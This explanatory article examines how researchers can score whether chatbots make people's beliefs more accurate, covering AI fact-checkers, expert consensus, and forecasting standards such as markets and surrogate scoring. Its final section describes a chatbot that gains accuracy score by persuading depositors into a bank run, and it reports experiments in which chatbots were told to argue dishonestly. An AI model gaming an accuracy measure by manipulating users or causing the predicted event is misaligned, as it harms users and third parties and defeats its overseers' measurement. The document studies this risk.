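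A high correlation, such as the 0.84 between Hackenburg and colleagues' AI checker and professional fact-checkers, also doesn't show how many labels are wrong. A checker that scored every claim 20 points too low would correlate perfectly with the right scores but would push many true claims below a cut-off of 50. To find the error rate, a researcher has to apply the study's own cut-off to a sample of its claims and count the labels that professionals reject.

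### Testing for political bias

A fact-checker most needs checking when its verdicts favour one side. In the US experiment, Lin and colleagues found that the chatbot arguing for Trump made less accurate statements than the one arguing for Kamala Harris, by about 22.5 points out of 100. They then had 12 other models write opening messages for both candidates, and the messages for Trump were less accurate with every model. This makes it unlikely that the gap came from one chatbot's quirks, but it doesn't rule out bias in the checker, because a Perplexity model rated all the messages.

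To test for that bias, Lin and colleagues showed 80 of the statements, with the AI's verdicts, to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans. On average, the raters agreed with each of the 80 verdicts, though the agreement was fairly mild, with a mean of 4.37 on a six-point scale with a midpoint of 3.5. This makes a large partisan bias less plausible. But seeing the verdicts may have influenced the raters, so asking people to rate the statements without them would have been more convincing.

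### Rating whole conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues used a web-searching Perplexity model to rate both the chatbots' claims and the theories that participants discussed. The model rated 91% of the theories false, 2% true (a score of 60 or above) and about 7% in between. Roughly 80 of the 3,996 participants therefore discussed a theory rated true, and about 280 discussed one rated in between. For these people, becoming more sceptical was not clearly an improvement.

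The 91% is believable for a sample that included a fake moon landing and a plot behind the 9/11 attacks. But Costello and colleagues define conspiracy theories partly by their conflict with publicly accepted accounts. A model that searches the web will mostly find those accounts, so it would tend to rate such theories false even in the rare cases where the accepted account was wrong. The sample also included the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. A web search can collect what people have written about that theory, but judging the evidence takes expertise.

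### When the checker shares the model's mistakes

AI models learn from much of the same text, so a checker may have learned the same falsehood as the model it is checking. Searching the web doesn't solve this if the falsehood is common there. Suppose a chatbot and a checker are each wrong about 10% of yes-or-no claims. The table compares the results when their mistakes are unrelated and when they are identical.

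| | Unrelated mistakes | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's claims that are true | 90% | 90% |
| Chatbot's claims that the checker rates true | 82% | 100% |
| Chatbot's false claims that the checker misses | 10% | 100% |

If the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the chatbot's, the chatbot looks somewhat worse than it is, because the checker also rejects some true claims. The chatbot looks perfect if both make the same mistakes. Real cases will fall somewhere in between, and the checker's overall error rate is the same in both columns, so you can't tell from it which case applies.

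The study by Lin and colleagues shows how hard this is to detect. The chatbot system in their US experiment combined GPT-4o with a Perplexity model, and a Perplexity model also rated its accuracy. The system's opening messages scored 66 on average, while the best of the 12 other models scored 62. The ratings can't show whether the system was more accurate because it could search the web or may have scored well because it relied on the same sources as the checker.

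The study by Hackenburg and colleagues had a similar overlap, since one version of GPT-4o checked claims made by other versions. The checker rejected 38% of the claims the March 2025 version made when the prompt asked for facts, so it wasn't obviously lenient. But it may still have missed many mistakes that the versions had in common.

A checker from another developer would help with mistakes that come from one company's training, but not with mistakes from sources that developers share. A better safeguard is to have people check a random sample of the claims the AI checker passed, using original records where possible. Shared mistakes will be among those claims, so a researcher who rechecks only the rejected claims will never find them.

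### What is easy to check

AI fact-checkers still can't rate everything a chatbot says. In the first three conspiracy experiments, the chatbots made an average of 35 claims per conversation, but Costello and colleagues focused on the 12 or 13 that were concrete, checkable and relevant to the theory. In the fourth experiment, they checked 31,769 of 60,979 claims, or 52%. The claims they left out included vague generalities, value judgements and inferences.

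Leaving vague claims unrated is sensible, because a rating of one would mean very little. But the accuracy score then omits the inferences through which paltering misleads people. A chatbot that states its falsehoods vaguely will also look more accurate than one that states them plainly.

The choice of questions can also bias belief scores. Fact-checkers mostly investigate claims they suspect are false, and Lee and colleagues found that only about 11% of PolitiFact's verdicts were true or mostly true. Suppose a researcher takes test questions from that archive and counts the other 89% as false. A chatbot that made people 10 points more doubtful about every claim would have an average accuracy gain of 0.89 × 10 − 0.11 × 10 = 7.8 points. With equal numbers of true and false claims, its gain would be zero.

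## When can expert consensus certify the truth?

Many questions in medicine, climate science and economics need someone who can weigh conflicting studies. For these, researchers can use expert consensus as the ground truth. It is a strong standard when many experts accept the exact claim being scored and have partly separate evidence for it. It is much weaker when they all rely on the same few studies, or when someone with a stake in the result chose the experts.

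### What counts as a consensus

A consensus can be a survey, a guideline, an assessment report or a panel vote, and each records agreement differently.

In 2012, the University of Chicago's Initiative on Global Markets asked 41 prominent economists whether they agreed that local limits on rent increases had improved the amount and quality of affordable housing in cities such as New York. Thirty-three disagreed and one agreed. The other seven were undecided, had no opinion or didn't answer.

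A guideline usually gives one recommendation on behalf of a whole organisation. For example, American and British colleges of obstetricians both backed immediate delivery when a woman's waters break prematurely at 34 weeks or later (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019, *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*). The colleges' agreement doesn't show what share of obstetricians would have agreed.

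Assessment reports often grade the certainty of their conclusions. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, called it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. On the harder question of how much the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled, it judged a range of 2.5 to 4°C "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66%. A probability like this is more useful for scoring beliefs than a count of experts.

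In December 2020, outside advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration voted 17 to 4, with one abstention, that the benefits of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine outweighed its risks for people aged 16 and over. Some of the four objected to including 16- and 17-year-olds, so the vote probably understates how far the advisers agreed about adults. A researcher who used the vote to score people's belief that the vaccine prevents COVID-19 would be judging that belief by the answer to a different question.

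### Why agreement is evidence

One reason to defer to experts is that each of them knows more of the evidence than an outsider does. Another is that a group can be more reliable than any of its members. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a version of this in 1785. Suppose five experts vote on a yes-or-no question and each has a probability p of being right. If their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right is

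p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

where the terms are the chances that exactly five, four and three of them are right. If p is 0.7, this comes to 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309, or about 0.84. With more experts it keeps rising towards 1.

Experts are independent in this sense if, once you know the true answer, learning that one expert made a mistake doesn't help you predict whether another will make it too. Experts who have read the same studies don't meet this condition. *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) gives the example of an innocent person's hair that the wind blows to a crime scene. Every juror sees the same hair, so adding jurors doesn't make the evidence less misleading.

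In their model, the evidence points to the truth with probability e, and each expert reads it correctly with probability r. Write M for the probability that most of the experts read it correctly, which comes from Condorcet's formula with r in place of p. The majority is then right with probability

e · M + (1 − e) · (1 − M)

The second term covers the lucky cases in which the evidence is misleading and most of the experts misread it. The result can't exceed e, however many experts there are. The table compares independent experts with experts who share their evidence, using e = 0.9 and r = 0.75, so that a single expert is right 70% of the time in both columns.

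| Number of experts | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 82% |
| 11 | 92% | 87% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 90% |

Whether experts rely on the same evidence makes little difference for a panel of five, but it matters much more for a large survey, where near-unanimity can be mistaken for near-certainty.

Shared training has a similar effect, because people who learned the same faulty method tend to make the same mistake. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. If n experts each estimate a number, their errors are equally large, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard formula for that smaller number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). If ρ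 is 0.2, a hundred experts are worth about 4.8 independent ones, and adding more experts never raises that figure above five.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, describe a fundamental tension between the two assumptions of Condorcet's theorem, that voters are independent and that they are competent. Holding fixed everything the experts share makes their remaining errors independent. But if they share a misleading study, each expert is then more likely to be wrong than right, and a larger majority is more likely to be wrong. So a researcher should ask how many separate studies support a consensus as well as how many people accept it. If five experts have reviewed ten trials by different teams, their agreement can be stronger evidence than that of a hundred who have all read the same trial.

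### How an outsider can judge experts

A researcher who studies chatbots is rarely a specialist in every subject on the test. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a non-specialist can reasonably trust one expert over another. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, credentials and appraisals by people who know the field, signs of bias, and track records.

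Experts' arguments are of limited help to outsiders, who usually can't check the premises. An outsider can still notice when one expert answers every objection and a rival leaves them unanswered. Goldman counts this as a sign of greater expertise but warns that a polished debater can give the same impression.

On agreement, Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Learning that a thousand followers agree with him adds nothing to learning what he thinks. In general, if expert X accepts a claim, then Y's agreement is further evidence for it only if

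P(Y accepts it | X accepts it and it is true) > P(Y accepts it | X accepts it and it is false)

If expert Y would agree with expert X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong, Y's agreement adds no evidence. But if Y would agree 90% of the time when X is right and 30% when X is wrong, Y's agreement triples the odds that X's claim is true. Y doesn't need separate data to provide this evidence, as long as Y checks X's reasoning and would sometimes reject it.

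In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle about followers is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Coady has a good case when followers choose their leader carefully. If a dozen experienced surgeons defer to one colleague on a difficult operation, their deference is evidence about that colleague's reliability, even though none of them has examined the question separately. But a researcher shouldn't count it as twelve more opinions on the operation.

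*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic about whether outsiders who try to choose between rival experts will end up with better justified beliefs. That is a serious problem for a patient whose doctors disagree and who still has to decide what to do. A researcher can often avoid it by leaving questions that experts dispute out of the test.

Goldman thinks track records may be an outsider's best evidence of expertise. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see. Outsiders can therefore verify the expertise of an astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right. Experts in other fields can build a similar record if someone notes their opinions before better evidence arrives.

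### How often accepted practice is overturned

Medicine has something like a track record, because researchers sometimes run randomised trials of treatments that doctors already use. Herrera-Perez and colleagues searched three leading journals for trials published between 2003 and 2017 (from 2011 for one journal). Among 3,017 trials of medical practices, they identified 396 reversals, in which an established practice turned out to be no better than an older or lesser alternative.

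Early delivery after a woman's waters break is one of them. In a trial published in 2016, 2% of babies developed sepsis after immediate delivery and 3% after doctors waited, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The babies delivered immediately had more trouble breathing.

The 396 reversals are 13% of all the trials, but 1,373 of the trials tested new practices, which could not count as reversals. Among the 1,644 trials of established practices, the share is 24%. It falls to 13% if we count only the 209 reversals confirmed by systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, a similar study of cancer journals from 2009 to 2018, found 64 reversals, which is 4% of its 1,542 trials, or 13% of the 495 that tested established practices.

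These percentages don't measure how often expert beliefs in general are wrong. Researchers mostly run trials of practices that somebody doubts, not of undisputed ones such as surgeons stopping heavy bleeding. Journal editors may also prefer surprising results. Both tendencies would make reversals more common among published trials than among medical practices as a whole.

"Established" is also a much weaker condition than "accepted by most experts", because Herrera-Perez and colleagues included practices that doctors used only intermittently, as long as there was proof of use outside trials. A reversal doesn't always show that a practice is useless. They counted annual mammograms for women in their forties as a reversal because a trial found no statistically significant drop in deaths from breast cancer. Deaths were 17% lower in the screened group, and the 95% interval ran from 34% lower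 to 4% higher, so a worthwhile benefit was still possible.

The percentages could also be too low for some beliefs, since many practices have never had a good trial. The percentages are most relevant to claims that an established treatment works better than a simpler one. If experts accept such a claim without a good trial, a researcher would be wrong to score people as though it were certain. The percentages have almost no bearing on the claim that viruses cause colds, which rests on a different kind of evidence.

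### Scoring against 80% agreement

If 80% of experts accept a claim, a researcher could score people's beliefs against 1, 0.8, or a separate estimate of the probability that the claim is true. The 80% is hard to interpret because the other 20% may be undecided or opposed. About 80% of the economists in the rent survey rejected the claim that rent limits had helped, but among the 34 who took a side, 97% rejected it. On the vaccine panel, 17 of the 21 votes cast (about 80%) were in favour and the other four were against.

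Suppose eight out of ten experts think a claim is more likely true than false, and a chatbot raises a user's belief in it from 0.60 to 0.90. A researcher then asks each expert for a probability and averages the answers. If the eight each say 0.65 and the other two each say 0.40, the average is 0.60. If the eight are certain and the other two each say 0.50, the average is 0.90.

| Standard | Target | Gain, plain distance | Gain, squared distance |
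|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the claim as true | 1 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| Share of experts who accept it | 0.8 | +0.10 | +0.03 |
| Average probability, mildly convinced experts | 0.6 | −0.30 | −0.09 |
| Average probability, confident experts | 0.9 | +0.30 | +0.09 |

Whether the user's change of mind counts as an improvement or a loss depends on how sure the experts are, and the 80% figure doesn't measure that.

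When the target is a probability, the researcher should use squared distance, because plain distance can give the wrong sign for the expected gain. For example, if the true chance is 0.6, the user's expected accuracy gain can be +0.06 while the plain distance to 0.6 gives −0.30.

Averaging the experts' probabilities is reasonable if they have all seen the same evidence. If each had started from even odds and seen entirely separate evidence, the average would be far too cautious. Multiplying the odds for the mildly convinced group gives (0.65/0.35)⁸ × (0.40/0.60)² ≈ 63 to 1, or a probability of about 98%. Moving to 0.90 would then have been a clear improvement. Real panels fall between these two cases, so a researcher should report how the score changes across plausible estimates.

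Scoring against 1 is fine when agreement is nearly complete and rests on a lot of separate evidence, as it does for antibiotics and colds. For contested claims, a separate probability estimate is better, though it takes more work and depends on how well the experts judge probabilities. The share of experts who agree is the right target only if the question is about the experts. For example, a researcher could ask users what percentage of the economists rejected the claim about rent limits, which has a known answer even if the economists were wrong about rents.

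### Who appoints the experts

Someone has to decide who counts as an expert, and that choice can determine what the consensus is. Governments and observer organisations nominate the IPCC's authors, and scientists on its elected bureau select them. Government delegates then approve the main summary line by line. This process gives the summary wide backing, but it also lets governments influence the wording.

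In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully, putting accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not slanting answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example.

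The order covers what models say and doesn't call for measuring users' beliefs. But testing a model for truthfulness requires an answer key, and the order doesn't name anyone to write one. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the memo in which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explained how to apply the order, doesn't either. Agencies must ask vendors for documents about their models and a way for users to report violations. They may also ask for results from the vendors' own tests for bias and accuracy.

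In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that this lets companies evaluate themselves. Hickok's organisation and others had warned OMB that buying xAI's model Grok violated the order, citing Grok's claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its apparent scepticism about the number of people killed in the Holocaust. The administration kept expanding its use of Grok. Historians could easily certify the answer about the Holocaust, but there was no one with the authority to enforce it.

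By October 2026, the government had given itself a larger role in the testing. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes a new contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for many agencies. In the clause, the GSA asks contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually, and mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", which several companies had criticised. The clause also lets the government test models for truthfulness, bias and "other factors determined by the Government", and suspend their use at any time. The same month, the Pentagon told its buyers in a memo that following the White House directives was mandatory, and gave them template contract language (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

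The main objection is that a certifier chosen by a government will certify what the government wants. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, argued that the order would in practice make companies conform to the administration's ideology. The order's text gives this worry some support by listing "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it associates with an ideology that displaces truth. But it is a factual question whether employers treat identical applications differently according to the applicant's apparent race, and researchers study it by sending out matched CVs. A certifier who took the order as a guide might treat one answer as ideological before looking at the results.

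Some of the order's complaints don't depend on politics. For example, it cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers, which historians of any party would call an error. The order also directs OMB to give vendors latitude in how they comply. The political risk is greatest on questions where the choice of experts changes the answer.

A developer who appoints the experts has a similar conflict of interest, because a favourable verdict helps sell the model. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The companies may have funded more promising drugs, but a gap that large is a good reason to want a panel the developer didn't choose.

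Researchers can reduce the problem by finalizing the questions and the panel before anyone sees the chatbot's answers, and by publishing the members' names, funding and dissenting opinions. They can also put the same questions to a second panel appointed by people with different interests. If a chatbot's score is positive with one panel and negative with the other, the researchers should report both scores and say which questions caused the difference.

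## How are forecasts and other unresolved questions scored?

Events will settle some questions, so researchers can score them without a panel of experts. If a user asks a chatbot whether a bank will fail this year, a researcher can record how likely the user thinks failure is before and after the conversation, then score the change against the outcome once the year ends. Forecasters call the moment when events settle a question its resolution.

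If a question is scored only after it resolves, fact-checkers, panels and governments don't choose the answer. The chatbot also can't have learned the answer in training. For that reason, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a continuing test of AI forecasters, uses only questions that have no known answer when the forecasters reply.

### What waiting costs

Some ForecastBench questions require forecasts for eight dates, from 7 days to 10 years ahead. By the time a ten-year forecast could be scored, nobody would still be using the chatbot that made it, so researchers tend to choose questions that resolve quickly. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) introduces a test with 30 new questions a day that all resolve the next day. These questions give developers fast feedback, but good advice about tomorrow's news is weak evidence that a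 chatbot will give good advice about whether a degree will be worthwhile.

Scoring only the questions that have already resolved can also bias the result. Suppose a chatbot discusses 100 questions of the form "Will this happen within ten years?", and 30 of the events happen, 10 of them in the first two years. A question can resolve before the deadline only if its event happens, so after two years the researcher has ten answers, all of them yes. A chatbot that convinced its users that everything would happen would get a perfect score. To avoid this, the researcher has to wait for the deadline and score all 100 questions together.

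Even when a question resolves later, a certifier still has to decide what happened, though this is usually much easier than judging a scientific dispute. If the government rescues the bank the day before it runs out of money, people can disagree about whether it failed. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that prediction markets, where people bet on events, game the criteria for resolving their questions. Official figures can also change, so ForecastBench rescores questions about published data when the source revises its numbers.

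### Good advice and bad luck

Suppose the true chance of a rail strike is 70%, and a chatbot's good advice moves a user from 50% to 70%. In 30% of such cases there is no strike, and the advice scores as harmful. The probabilities match those in the painting example, so the advice again reduces squared error by 0.04 on average. But a single case scores +0.16 if the strike happens and −0.24 if it doesn't.

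The two possible scores are 0.40 apart, so the standard deviation is 0.40 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.18. This is more than four times the average gain, so we can learn almost nothing about the advice from a single question. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average is 0.18/√n. The average gain reaches twice its standard error at about 84 questions.

Even then, the researcher has only about an even chance of getting a statistically significant result, because the measured average falls below the true average half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 165 questions. Smaller improvements require far more questions, as the table shows for users who start at 50% and move to the true chance.

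| True chance | Average gain | Standard deviation | Questions needed for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 9 |
| 70% | 0.04 | 0.18 | 84 |
| 60% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 384 |
| 55% | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 1,584 |

Recruiting more people doesn't solve this, because a thousand users who discuss the same strike all share one outcome. Related questions help less than they seem to. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) warns that ForecastBench questions that differ only in date can depend on each other. Eight forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones, by the formula for experts with correlated errors.

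Luck affects contests between forecasters in the same way. *Foresight Arena* (2026) describes the statistical power of its 50-round evaluation as marginal. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

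### Forecasts in the persuasion quiz

Eighteen of the 54 questions in the quiz by Liu and colleagues were forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. These questions had no correct answer yet, so the researchers gave the advisers the trend over the previous two weeks instead. They treated arguing for the trend as honest advice and arguing against it as dishonest. The quiz took place on 10 February 2025, and the researchers recorded the outcomes on 24 February.

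Fourteen of the 18 trends continued. On the other four, an adviser who followed honest instructions and argued for the trend argued for the wrong answer. Claude could also depart from the trend, because its prompt told it to treat the answer it thought most likely as correct. Liu and colleagues therefore had a language model read the conversations and classify which side the adviser had taken. Overall compliance with Claude was 67.5% by either method.

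Comparing the quiz averages with and without the forecasts gives rough scores for the forecasts. People working alone got about half of them right. With Claude's help, they got about 59% right when its instructions were honest and 45% when they were dishonest. This 14-point gap is much smaller than the 34-point gap on the factual questions.

However, Claude was about as persuasive on forecasts as on facts. People chose the trend about 78% of the time when Claude was supposed to argue for it and 43% when it was supposed to argue against it, a gap of 35 points. The main reason accuracy changed less is that the trend was sometimes wrong. If the gap were the same on every question, arguing for the trend instead of against it would raise accuracy on the 14 questions where the trend was right and lower it on the 4 where it was wrong, for a net effect of 35 × (14 − 4)/18, or about 19 points.

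These estimates rest on only 18 questions. Some are closely related (the S&P 500 and Tesla's share price), and some were hardly in doubt (whether Mike Johnson would still be Speaker of the US House of Representatives two weeks later). Eighteen questions like these are too few to show whether forecasts have a truth advantage.

### Do AI assistants improve people's forecasts?

An early trial found large improvements, but it also shows how much one question can affect the result. In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people to forecast six quantities for the end of the year (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). One group could consult a GPT-4-Turbo model instructed to reason like a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional forecasting record. Another group could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things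 have happened before). The control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

Compared with the control group, people's errors were 24% smaller with the careful assistant and 28% smaller with the biased one, even though the biased assistant's own forecasts were worse on all six questions. Its forecast for the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea in December was 471% too high, while the careful assistant's was 20% too high.

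The ranking depended on one question about the Bitcoin network's computing power, which the careful assistant underestimated by 49%. Without that question, errors were 41% smaller with the careful assistant and 29% smaller with the biased one. Six outcomes are too few to establish which assistant is better, however many people take part. The trial also collected no forecasts before the conversation, so it can compare groups but can't measure how far anyone's belief moved.

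*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an experiment that recorded people's forecasts before and after they received advice. When people saw a single source of advice, they gave it a weight of 0.65 in their final forecasts if it came from a company's AI, and 0.55 if it came from a personal AI or a human expert. On average, the final forecasts were more accurate than the initial ones. Someone who starts at 50% and gives a weight of 0.55 to good advice of 70% ends at 61%. Under squared error, that captures about 80% of the possible gain, so people can be fairly cautious about advice and still get most of its benefit.

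AI forecasters have improved greatly since 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But a good AI forecast helps users only if they use it well.

In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), 77 people forecast questions from the prediction market Polymarket, 35 without AI and 42 with it. The table shows their average squared errors, multiplied by 100. Answering 50% to every question would score 25.

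| Forecasters | Number | Error |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| The AI models alone | 4 | 5.5 |
| Market price | | 3.5 |

The 42 people with AI had an average error of about 13.6, hardly better than people without it. The differences among them are large, but Ming grouped them afterwards by how they had worked, and two of the groups had only nine members. The people who reasoned with the AI also scored much higher on curiosity and intellectual humility, so they may have differed in other ways that affected their forecasts.

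### Market prices and crowd forecasts

An interim standard is a stand-in for the true answer that lets a researcher score beliefs before a question resolves. A good one also reduces the role of luck. If the researcher somehow knew that the true chance of the rail strike was 70%, the user who moved from 50% to 70% would gain exactly 0.04, strike or no strike. In practice the researcher has only an estimate, m, and the gain becomes

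(p0 − m)² − (p1 − m)²

If m is 0.60, the gain is zero, and if m is lower, the good advice scores as harmful. The score no longer depends on luck, which averages out over many questions, but it now depends on errors in the standard, which may not average out.

The most common estimate is a market price. A contract that pays $1 if the strike happens and trades at 60 cents implies a probability of roughly 60%. In ForecastBench's original design, Karger and colleagues scored forecasts on unresolved market questions by their squared distance from the previous day's price or crowd forecast. When a question resolved, they replaced that score with one based on the outcome. Including unresolved questions also avoids a bias towards events that happen early.

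This method assumes that the crowd has used the available evidence well, and there is good support for this assumption. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench data, compared 527 forecasters, most of them AI systems, with the market prices supplied with the questions. Of the forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after correction for the number of comparisons. The two that came closest were an AI system from the company Cassi and the superforecasters' median forecast. For most people, then, advice that moves them towards the price probably moves them towards the truth. The evidence is strongest for nearly settled questions, because half of the prices were within five points of 0% or 100%.

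Scoring against market prices rewards agreement with the market over accuracy when an AI has evidence that traders have missed. Suppose the market puts the chance of a strike at 60%, but the AI finds a little-noticed union vote that makes the true chance 90%, and moves a user from 50% to 90%. The interim gain is 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08, although the expected gain at resolution is +0.16. An AI that repeated the market price would get a perfect interim score.

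Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes how, after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, markets swung hard towards expecting the US Federal Reserve to stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. An AI that had persuaded its users to ignore the market would have scored badly until the next rate decision. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a reason to choose an example that favours them, but one case is enough to show that the problem is real.

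Prices can also become circular if many traders consult the same chatbot. Its mistakes can enter the price, which then appears to confirm what the chatbot told everyone else. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but made the crowd less accurate. Schoenegger and colleagues tested for this effect and found no consistent evidence of it.

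### Predicting another panel

Many questions are never traded on a market. Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock proposed reciprocal scoring for these in 2021. A researcher divides skilled forecasters into two panels that can't communicate, and rewards each member for predicting the other panel's median forecast. That median then serves as the interim standard. The method works even for questions that can never resolve, such as how many lives a rejected policy would have saved.

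The method assumes that both panels are well informed and trying to find the right answer. If they are, a member's best guess about what other careful people will conclude is usually what the evidence supports. But members are rewarded for predicting the other panel's opinion, so a member who has private evidence for 80% but expects the other panel to settle on 40% does better by answering 40%. If both panels share a misconception, a chatbot that corrects it will appear to mislead its users. Researchers can look for shared misconceptions by giving the panels some questions that will resolve and checking their accuracy.

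### Correcting a stand-in for its errors

If researchers know how often a stand-in is wrong, they can allow for it. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) sets out a method for a stand-in z that gives a yes-or-no answer, as the two-week trend does. Write e1 for the chance that z is 0 when the true answer is 1, and e0 for the chance that z is 1 when the true answer is 0. If G(1) and G(0) are the accuracy gains for the two possible true answers, the corrected gain is

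[(1 − e0) · G(1) − e1 · G(0)] / (1 − e0 − e1) when z = 1

[(1 − e1) · G(0) − e0 · G(1)] / (1 − e0 − e1) when z = 0

On average, the corrected gain equals the gain against the true answer. Suppose both error rates are 4/18, the share of trends that reversed in the quiz. For the user who moved from 50% to 70%, the possible gains of +0.16 and −0.24 become +0.32 and −0.40. The average is still 0.04. Without the correction, the average would be only 0.004, which would make good advice look almost worthless.

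The larger scores are also noisier, with a standard deviation of 0.35, up from 0.18. The researcher therefore needs about 308 questions to reach two standard errors, compared with 84 for the true outcomes.

The correction assumes that the error rates are known and are the same for every question. A two-week trend is almost always right about who will be Speaker of the House but much less reliable about share prices, so a single error rate would be wrong for both. Without a record of past errors, the method can use another forecaster's report as the stand-in and estimate the error rates from how often the forecasters agree, which works if their mistakes are independent. If they have all read the same misleading article, their agreement makes the estimated error rates too low, and the score rewards anyone who agrees with them.

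*Replication Markets* (2020) describes an attempt to use surrogate scoring for forecasts about scientific claims, including questions that would not resolve. Without the true answers, the researchers could say little about whether they had identified the best experts.

### Answers that are surprisingly common

The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a different method, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. Each person answers a question and predicts what share of people will give each answer. A person's answer then earns

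log(share who gave that answer / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. A second part of the score rewards good predictions of the shares. Suppose 30% of people say a bank will fail, but the average prediction was 15%. That answer earns log 2, or about 0.69. The other 70% say it won't fail, against a prediction of 85%, and earn −0.19. A minority answer can therefore beat the majority's.

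The reasoning is that people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think, so those who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than other people do. A person's honest answer is therefore the one most likely to be more common than the group predicted on average. The argument assumes a large group whose members start from the same background beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule.

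The truth serum gives people a reason to report what they believe, but they can sincerely believe something false. If a chatbot has quietly persuaded thousands of people that a sound bank is about to fail, that answer will be more common than people predicted, and the people it misled will score well. The truth serum is therefore a poor way to decide which answers are true when measuring a chatbot's influence, although it could help discourage participants from exaggerating how much they changed their minds.

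### Consistency between forecasts

Researchers can detect some errors without any stand-in for the truth. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) lists rules that related probabilities must satisfy, and researchers could apply the same rules to people's forecasts. If someone gives a bank a 40% chance of failing by March and a 30% chance of failing by June, at least one number is wrong, because a bank that fails by March has also failed by June. If they give it a 40% chance of failing this year and an 80% chance of surviving, the errors in the two numbers add up to at least 20 percentage points.

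These checks assume only the rules of probability, and they give no credit for agreeing with a crowd. They can show that some belief is mistaken, but they can't show that a belief is right, because beliefs can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. For example, a chatbot could remove the second person's contradiction by moving them to a 95% chance that the bank fails and a 5% chance that it survives. If the bank is sound, they would then be much further from the truth.

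### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast can also affect the event it is about. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt named this performative prediction in 2020. Suppose a sound bank has a 5% chance of failing, and its depositors believe this. A chatbot persuades them that the chance is 90%, so they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Their squared error falls from 0.90 to 0.01, so the chatbot gets an accuracy gain of 0.89 out of a possible 1.

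Comparing against a control group doesn't reveal the problem. People who never spoke to the chatbot still thought the bank was safe, and the same bank failed, so they look badly misinformed. The opposite happens when people act on a good warning. If a chatbot convinces a town that the river will flood its streets, and residents keep the water out with sandbags, the warning scores as false.

Training a chatbot on its users' accuracy can give it an incentive to cause events. Suppose depositors believe whatever forecast p the chatbot gives them, and the bank's chance of failing becomes 0.1 + 0.8p. A forecast of 50% leads to a 50% chance of failure, so it is accurate after depositors react. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call this a fixed point in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. The forecast's expected squared error is 0.25.

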